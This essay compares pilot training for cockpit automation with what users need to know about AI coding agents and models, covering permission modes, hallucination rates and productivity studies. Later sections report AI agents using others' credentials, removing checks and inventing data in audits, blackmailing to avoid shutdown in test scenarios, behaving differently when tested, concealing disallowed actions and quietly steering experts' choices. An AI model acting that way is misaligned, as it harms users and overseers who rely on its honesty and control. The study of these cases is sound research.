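The 2013 working group on flight deck automation recommended different remedies for existing and new aircraft. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a summary of its recommendations, recommends training on how the systems in existing fleets depend on each other. For new aircraft, it recommends that manufacturers design systems that are easier for crews to understand.

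The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) now includes the training half of this advice. It says that pilots should understand how automated systems work, how to operate and monitor them, and what to do when they fail or behave unexpectedly. The circular is for US airlines, charter operators and training centres that fly jets with more than one pilot. It is not binding, and airlines can meet the training rules in other ways.

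A pilot should be able to select, interpret and anticipate the normal modes, and explain how each one affects related systems. One learning objective is to know whether a mode controls speed by pitching the nose or by changing engine thrust. The A320 pilot in Hutchins's interviews who raised his target speed to descend faster needed to know this distinction.

The circular also follows researchers' advice on how to teach. Training should use scenarios drawn from real events and include failed sensors that feed the automation false data. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can train pilots for every malfunction. It also discourages airlines from ranking combinations of automation in rigid "levels", because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other systems on and off separately. Airlines should instead explain which combinations suit which situations, and leave room for unusual ones.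 They should also identify suitable opportunities for flying by hand.

Some of the advice concerns procedures, which an airline can change more cheaply than its courses or cockpits. Pilots should check the mode display after every selection and every distraction. One airline used to require a passenger announcement when the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. It dropped the rule after realising that the announcement distracted one pilot just when controllers were likely to assign a new altitude.

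In January 2026 the FAA still listed the 2022 circular as active. According to Aviation Daily's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance*, a senior official had described it as a first edition that the agency would expand in later years.

In *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, Mohrmann (2026) argues that airlines train pilots mainly to follow procedures, and that heavy practice in this erodes their ability to adapt. He thinks pilots should begin by assuming that they do not fully understand a situation, and turn to a set procedure once they have recognised it. He tried mindfulness training to prepare pilots for ambiguous situations and found tentative signs of a benefit. The aim is to prepare pilots to notice when their mental model, which will always have gaps, has stopped working.

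### Drivers of partly automated cars

Airline pilots receive weeks of training on a new aircraft, but someone who buys a car that steers and keeps its distance from other traffic can usually drive it away at once. According to *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (2019), these systems change the driver's task from manual to supervisory control. Drivers now have the job that pilots took on with glass cockpits in the 1980s, but usually without formal training.

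Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins, who had led the study of pilots learning to fly the A320, argued for minimum training standards in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers* (2019) summarised their concern that, without proper training, crashes could still occur even though the systems are designed to respond to conflicts on the road. Casner told Jalopnik, in *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes*, that the aviation industry had put real work into training, whereas with cars he saw only "assumptions".

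Mauro and colleagues' four questions suggest that a driver would need to learn whether the system controls steering, speed or both, what it uses to find the lane and the car ahead, where its target speed comes from, and what it does when it can no longer detect the lane. The answers fit on a page, but drivers, like pilots, also have to think of the right one at the right moment.

In May 2025 the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reported that most drivers receive little or no training in these technologies. The foundation, an American road safety charity, was studying how to persuade drivers to take up training. The finding does not measure what drivers know. Some may learn a good deal from experience, but airline pilots still had gaps in their knowledge after a thousand hours. People interviewed by Jalopnik worried that drivers were guessing from the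 brand names what their systems could do.

There is some evidence that training would help. In the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), Steve Gooding, director of a British motoring charity, welcomed a report on ways to train drivers to take over safely from an automated system. He said the difficulty would be making the training happen, and the risk was that drivers would be left to read the manual, which hardly anyone does.

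Norman doubts that informed drivers would be enough. In a later essay, he wrote that a professional flight crew may have minutes to respond when something goes wrong, while a driver has perhaps a second. He also thinks it unreasonable to require a trained driver to stay ready to take over, because someone who watches a system work properly for hundreds of hours will come to expect that it always does. Even a driver who knows every limit of the system may be looking elsewhere when the car reaches one. Training can teach drivers when to be most alert, but it cannot give them more time to react, so the design of the car matters even more than the design of the cockpit.

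## What must people know to work with AI assistants and agents?

A partly automated car only stays in its lane and keeps its distance from other traffic, while an AI agent takes on whatever task a person describes, using tools to read and edit files, run commands or send messages. Developers who use agents to write software, much like the first pilots of glass cockpits, must learn a new system to do work they already know.

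### Fixing a failing test

Developers write tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right answer. Suppose an online shop should take 10 percent off orders over £100, and the test for this discount fails. The developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, types "fix the failing test" and turns to other work. Mauro and colleagues' four questions about a mode also apply to the agent: what it controls, what data it uses, what its goal is, and what happens when it succeeds or fails.

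The agent could make a failing test pass by changing either the code that calculates the discount or the test itself. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, new sessions normally start in auto mode, in which the agent edits files in the project folder without asking. It can also push its changes, sending them to the shared copy of the code that colleagues use, so developers can't assume that its work stays in a private draft.

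In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews riskier actions before they run. By default, it blocks the agent from disabling a test that guards security. But ordinary edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so users can't easily tell from the list of blocked actions whether anything would stop the agent from deleting such a test with a simple edit. Pilots had similar difficulty when the altitude set on one panel limited a descent programmed on another.

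The agent's data are the developer's request, any standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and whatever files and test results it has looked at. If it has read the discount code but not the checkout page that also uses that code, its fix may break the checkout page. The data can also shrink when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. If a developer says "don't push" at the start, the classifier will block pushes, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and condensing can remove it. To guarantee that pushes stay blocked, the developer has to add a "deny rule" to the settings, which few people would guess after seeing the agent follow instructions given in conversation.

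The agent's goal is harder to pin down. "Fix the failing test" could mean correcting the discount or just making the test pass, and a human colleague would know which was meant. People can't always foresee how broadly an agent will apply their instructions. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to monitoring notices too and disabled a security alert. This example comes from HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026).

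The program around an agent partly determines what happens when the agent gets stuck. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for permission. In an unattended job, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on.

How a model responds to an obstacle is less predictable. Auto mode encourages it to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. In audits where OpenAI had AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour, models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were holding up the work, and invented substitute data without telling the user, according to HeadTopics. Such audits show what a model can do when pushed, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

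### Permission settings as modes

Claude Code combines a language model, which chooses the actions, with a conventional program, which determines whether they go ahead. Anthropic explains that the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. The program has modes, as an autopilot does. The table shows what happens if the agent tries to delete the only copy of a notes file that the developer wrote last week and keeps in the project folder.

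| Mode | What happens to the notes |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the developer |
| Accept edits | The agent deletes them without asking |
| Plan (the agent should only read and propose) | Depending on the session, the classifier reviews the command, Claude Code asks, or the deletion goes ahead |
| Auto | The classifier reviews the command, and by default it blocks irreversible deletion of files older than the session |
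| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses, unless the developer approved such commands in advance |
| Bypass permissions | The agent deletes them without asking |

Accept edits mode lets the agent delete this file, while auto mode probably does not. A developer could easily assume that the agent's freedom increases from manual to accept edits to auto, but that order is wrong for this file. The FAA discourages airlines from ranking combinations of automation in rigid levels, and the same advice would suit coding agents.

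Developers can also change modes without meaning to. Pressing Shift and Tab together normally moves Claude Code to its next mode. If the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. Approval also changes the mode, which may become auto. In a session started with bypass permissions enabled, the approval option reads "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS". That option names the new mode, whereas an A320 pilot who chose a lower altitude could activate open descent with no such notice.

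Some changes happen without a command from the developer. Auto mode pauses after repeated blocks and resumes when the developer approves the blocked action. A running session can also drop out of auto mode if an administrator turns it off for the organisation. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends some of the broad permissions the developer granted earlier, such as permission to run any command, and restores them when it leaves.

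Claude Code's terminal window names the current mode in a status bar, but in terminal sessions where bypass permissions is available, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's restrictions. The model is still instructed not to edit anything, but if it tries to, the edit goes through. A developer who sees "Plan mode on" therefore has to remember how the session began to know whether the agent is unable to edit the code or has only been told not to.

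Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, arranges the same choices differently. Its sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it asks for permission. The usual sandbox setting lets the agent edit the project and run routine commands, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it keeps network access off unless the developer turns it on. Claude Code also has a sandbox, separate from its modes. As with vertical navigation on different aircraft, a developer who switches tools can still ask what the agent can reach and when it will stop for permission, but has to relearn the settings.

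### Behaviour that no manual lists

Developers can learn permission modes much as pilots learn autopilot modes. The model itself is harder to learn, because nobody has a complete list of its states or of the rules for moving between them. OpenAI writes that it cannot test a model in every environment the model might encounter, so it relies on tests in more limited settings. Users have far fewer tests to go on. They mostly learn tendencies, such as "it usually updates the tests when it changes the code", which can hold a hundred times and then fail.

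The tendencies differ from one model to another. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that penalises models for guessing instead of declining to answer. The firm uses the results to calculate a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining. The firm published the first two figures in the table in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the others in October and November.

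| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A person who is used to Gemini 4 Argon has learned, correctly, that it seldom answers when it does not know. That belief becomes dangerous if the person switches to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the tone of a single answer is unlikely to correct it. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe everyday use, where models will know more of the answers.

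Rankings don't settle which model is better at a particular job. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on others, including colour perception. Some of what a user learns about one model still applies to others, because models share weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks into 11 causes. On a task that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. A user who has learned that one model overlooks a decisive detail in a photograph should expect others to do so too.

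### High averages and uneven reliability

A model can get nearly everything right and still be hard to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

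The difference matters most to someone who delegates a series of small steps. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another, it has about a 74 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error. A user who judged the model by a single step would greatly overestimate its reliability over the whole series.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It was built only from starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and all its questions are single exchanges, with no tools or long tasks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. The developer in the example may therefore need to check the agent's reading of a screenshot more carefully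 than its reading of the code.

### From one context to another

What people learn about an AI model in one setting may not hold in another, and the companies that train the models have run into the same problem. Pilots, by contrast, could assume that an autopilot mode would follow the same rules wherever they flew.

In fictional scenarios that researchers built to tempt them, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the training meant to make the models behave well, nearly all of which consisted of chat conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it did not carry over to tests in which the model could act.

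The researchers then tried several remedies on older models. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3 percent. Conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked best, bringing the rate to about zero, even though they resembled the test least, since the model had no tools and no dilemma of its own. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases that resembled the test brought no improvement in such audits.

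Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried some training that did not carry over to new settings before they found training that did. Users see only the finished model, so they cannot tell which parts of its good behaviour depend on the setting. Careful behaviour in conversation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how Claude will behave with access to a company's files.

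Tests of a model can mislead because the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour to suit what the test appears to measure. OpenAI found that models especially prone to this respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect them to behave better when observed. The tests were still worth running, since models that scored better in them tended to do better in real use. A developer who tries out an agent on a few sample tasks runs the same kind of test on a much smaller scale.

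### Updates

Even slight differences between versions of the 737-300's software gave pilots trouble with data entry. Claude Code's page on permission modes alone ties particular behaviours to at least twenty version numbers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers at first had to turn on auto mode with a special command. Most sessions now begin in auto mode unless the developer has chosen another. Someone who learned that a new session asks before changing anything would now be wrong, and the terminal shows a notice of the change only once.

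That change was documented, but changes in the model's behaviour are harder to notice. In the table, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's flagship fell from 92 to 51 percent in one release, then rose to 59 in a later one. A user who had learned to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would have been too suspicious of GPT-6 Astra, and one who had become less wary with GPT-6 Astra would have had slightly more reason for suspicion after the next update. Experience with a model is useful for as long as the model lasts, which is often only months, whereas the pilots in Hutchins's study were still learning the A320's managed modes after a year and a half.

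### What behaviour documents allow a user to predict

AI companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution that explains how Claude should act and why. Unlike a page on permission modes, these documents cover what the model should do when instructions or values conflict. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. If an airline's chat assistant refuses to discuss a rival's fares, a user who knows this order can guess that the airline told it not to, and that rephrasing the question is unlikely to help.

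These documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, and the company then has to train the model to match. They are therefore less reliable than a correct autopilot manual, which describes what the autopilot will do every time. Kutasov and colleagues trained an experimental model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that act admirably, and its rate of blackmail in one fictional test fell from 65 to 19 percent. The training changed the model's behaviour, but the model still sometimes acted against the document. Because the model was experimental and the scenario was designed to tempt it, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models for failures to follow the Model Spec and reports the results when it releases the models.

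The documents are also too general for many practical questions. The developer can't learn from guidance on honesty or the ranking of instructions whether the agent will read the checkout page before it changes the discount code.

Documents that describe how a company intends its AI to behave are more useful for interpreting a surprise afterwards than for predicting one. Pilots whose aircraft behaved oddly often could not tell whether the automation had failed or was working as designed. If a coding agent hides an error, the developer can use such a document to be fairly sure the company did not intend it, and can report a fault instead of learning to work around a feature. If the agent refuses an instruction, the document may show that the company intended the refusal.

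### Asking the system to explain itself

Pilots looked for answers to Wiener's three questions in a few abbreviations on a display, whereas a developer can ask an AI assistant "Why did you do that?" and get a fluent paragraph. If such answers were reliable, people would have much less to learn about the assistant.

An agent's answers about what it has done are the easiest to check. When it reports that it has fixed the test, the developer can check the list of changed lines to see whether it changed the discount code or the test. Anthropic has built some checks of this kind into Claude Code. When the agent in auto mode delegates work to a second agent, a classifier reviews the second agent's work and report, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem. If a developer says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent cannot lift the restriction by concluding that the review has taken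 place.

An agent's reasons are harder to check, and sometimes there is nothing to check them against. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training texts that would make it seem natural for an AI to accept correction by people, even in extreme cases. The agent added an exception he had not requested, which allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. After the experiment failed, he pressed the agent for an explanation. It acknowledged adding the clause and said when it had done so, but it found no reason in its notes or the transcript and could only guess why. Lundqvist took the episode as a sign that Claude underperforms on tasks it dislikes, though he called his evidence "highly anecdotal".

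The reasoning that many models write out as they work is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In response, Lindsey's team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which an ordinary user cannot do. He also mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and OpenAI now tests whether its models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. In those cases, the agent's account would be wrong about what the developer most needs to know.

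An agent's answers about its future behaviour can also mislead. If a developer asks whether it would ever change a test to make it pass, an agent that has learned its company's principles can give the approved answer whether or not it acts on them. Kutasov and colleagues say a key risk of their method is that the model might memorise the constitution without internalising it.

Checking a model's predictions about its own abilities also takes many examples. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asks models about their abilities on 13 kinds of visual task and measures their accuracy with hundreds of questions for each, including 827 math problems that depend on a figure. A developer who asks a model "Are you good at reading charts?" has perhaps a dozen past charts to check the answer against.

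An AI system's most useful response may be that it does not know the answer, because users then do not have to work out the limits of its knowledge themselves. Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer 96 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 41 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. People who use GPT-6.2 Astra therefore have to rely more on their own judgement, and they need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

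## Do experienced professionals judge AI systems accurately?

A coding agent's explanations of its own behaviour can be wrong, so its users judge it mostly from experience. They use these judgements to decide which tasks to give it, how closely to check its work and when to take over. Researchers can test people's judgements of AI systems by comparing them with measurements, such as the time a task takes or the share of correct answers.

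### How much time developers think they save

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code is public. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on each one.

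The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, and two Anthropic models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in working time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
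|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers misjudged what the AI contributed, but they were reasonably good at estimating their work in general. The tasks they expected to take longer usually did, both with AI (a correlation of 0.64) and without it (0.59).

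The measured times came from the developers' own task records, so they had some evidence against their own estimate. But a 19 percent difference does not show up in any single task. To find it, a developer would have to compare the average times for tasks done with and without AI, allowing for differences in difficulty. With about 15 tasks per person, even that comparison would have given an unclear answer.

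It is more certain that developers misjudged the effect of AI than that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent more time, so the true slowdown may have been close to zero, but the 20 percent saving that developers reported is far outside that range.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may explain why slower work felt faster. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and warned that they had too little data to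 be sure of any one.

### Later tools and later estimates

The trial tested tools from early 2025, and newer ones probably do save time. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

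*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these data as an unreliable guide to the real effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

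All this probably makes the measured savings too small. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the data suggest newer models meaningfully speed up developers.

Developers may be better at predicting which tasks AI will help with than how much it will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. The true difference could be larger, because developers presumably withheld from the experiment some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

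Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who had been programming for 12 years on average and using coding agents for seven months. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that would have taken a long time by hand but matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

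There are several reasons to think that these answers are too high:

- Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. They were different people answering a different question, but the two results are hard to reconcile.
- Seven respondents claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.
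- METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may also have been unusually enthusiastic.

Researchers can also estimate time savings without asking people. A METR researcher had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR (2026) reported time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. These estimates cover only tasks that staff chose to give the agent, and they depend on one AI model's assessment of another's work.

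Developers may also misjudge the benefit of AI because they immediately notice that they write code faster, while much of the resulting delay falls on the colleagues who review it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of programming work at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised the amount of code that people produced, but reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more code back for changes. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the time to review and accept a change rose by 49 percent, from about 7 days to 10.5, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

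### From one answer to the next

Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult physics problem can safely assume the colleague can also add up a restaurant bill. People make similar assumptions about AI models, but the models' strengths and weaknesses do not follow the same pattern.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people judging where else a model might succeed after seeing what it had got right or wrong. These judgments were consistent enough for a computer program to predict them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to trust them with.

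A stronger model can leave a user worse off than a weak one if the user overestimates it. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Relying on the model is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 90 percent of the time. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so the user does the work by hand and loses nothing. The user may believe a stronger model is 95 percent reliable on a task where it is right only 80 percent of the time, and so rely on it. For every 100 such questions, the user gains 80 units from the right answers and loses 180 from the wrong ones.

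People also struggle to tell how much to trust a particular answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures this with expected calibration error, which compares how sure people are with how often they are right. If someone is 90 percent sure of ten answers and only six are correct, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The error was much larger for people who read a model's answer and its standard explanation than for the model's own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were overconfident too, but their confidence was still a better guide to accuracy than their explanations.

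Wrong answers from an AI can also make people less willing to say they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments from July 2026, with 3,132 participants, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. Participants answered hard questions and could always reply that they did not know. Some received AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. With these suggestions, participants said they did not know far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

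All of these experiments used test questions rather than participants' own professional work. Quattrociocchi's group also gave people a much worse adviser than any current model, so their results show how people respond to a confident mistake but not how often they will encounter one.

### When a better system makes a worse team

An update to an AI system can make an operator's knowledge of where it fails out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse,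 even though the system is more accurate overall.

To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers to play a game. In each of 150 rounds, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect calculation, for a net gain of zero that round. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on every object that was both blue and square. Players could earn money only by discovering the rule.

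Halfway through, some players received a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares. The improved Marvin could make its 15 mistakes on those same blue squares, or it could get every blue square right and make its mistakes on 15 large red circles. The table shows what a player would earn from 100 objects.

| What the player does | Old Marvin (80% right) | New Marvin, errors among the blue squares (85% right) | New Marvin, errors on large red circles (85% right) |
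|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Calculates for blue squares, accepts the rest | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Knows the new Marvin's errors exactly | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

A player who has learned to avoid blue squares loses nearly all of their earnings when Marvin's errors shift to other objects. The player now uses calculations for 20 objects that Marvin gets right and accepts 15 wrong answers, earning $0.20 (65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16). A player who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn five times as much.

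The workers' results followed this pattern, though less starkly. Players whose Marvin improved without making new kinds of mistake earned more than players who had no update. Players whose Marvin improved but failed in new places earned less, because they had to learn its mistakes again. Their earnings then stabilized. Relearning a system's mistakes could take much longer outside the game, because players found out after every choice whether they had been right, while a doctor would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back.

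Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score for updates, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above, the update that fails on red circles scores 65 out of 80, or 81 percent. They then retrained simple prediction programs on more records of criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The programs became more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40 to 76 percent.

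Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the model during training for each new mistake on a case the old version got right. The researchers found that a moderate penalty made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavier one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by adjusting the penalty for each user, since a new mistake matters only to people who would have relied on the old answer.

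The programs in these studies made a single kind of prediction, while today's models do thousands of kinds of work. Their developers can hardly list every answer that users have come to trust. But however a system works, the effect Bansal and colleagues demonstrated requires only a user who has learned where the system fails and an update that changes where it fails.

### Choices that experts take for their own

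Experts can also misjudge how much an AI system influences them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, gives the details.

The analysts evaluated a fictional programme that advised farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They made four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as whether to count every farm in a cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme. For each choice, the researchers told each agent to favour one method, picked at random, and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for that method without distorting the data, and drop it if the evidence contradicted it.

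The analysts chose the method the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued for the other method, and in 6 percent when it agreed with them.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77 percent used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent said the arguments came from the AI. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 percent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

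Every option in this trial was defensible, and accepting a sound argument is not a mistake. The 52 percent may also have been partly right. TecnoAndroid reports that 54 percent of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36 percent when it did not. This effect was much smaller than the effect on the choice of methods, and in the researchers' main analysis it fell just short of statistical significance.

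The trial does show that the analysts would have given unreliable accounts of the agent's role in their work. Someone reading their reports would assume that the choice of method was an expert's independent judgment. If many analysts used the same model, they could all share the same bias without knowing it.

The agents may well have improved the work. The 50 analysts who used one finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agent from the effect of skill.

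### Does practice help?

In METR's first trial, more than half of the developers had never used Cursor. Developers who already knew it were slowed down by a similar amount to those who didn't, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. That is a short time to learn a complicated tool, but the developers were already confident that it was helping.

Longer experience changes how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. They did so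 in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulated flight had also learned to fit their methods to the situation.

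The data cannot show whether experienced users intervene at the right moments. Among all Claude Code users, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), which suggests that people often had information the agent lacked. But Anthropic counted only interruptions, not the mistakes that users missed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

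Knowing the subject of the work seems to matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded, using evidence such as passing tests. Novices' sessions succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices abandoned the session without producing any code 19 percent of the time, against 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

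In this study, an accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules the program must enforce. People outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as people in them (26 percent compared with 30 percent). The knowledge that helped was mostly existing knowledge of the field, which lets people say what they want and notice when the result is wrong.

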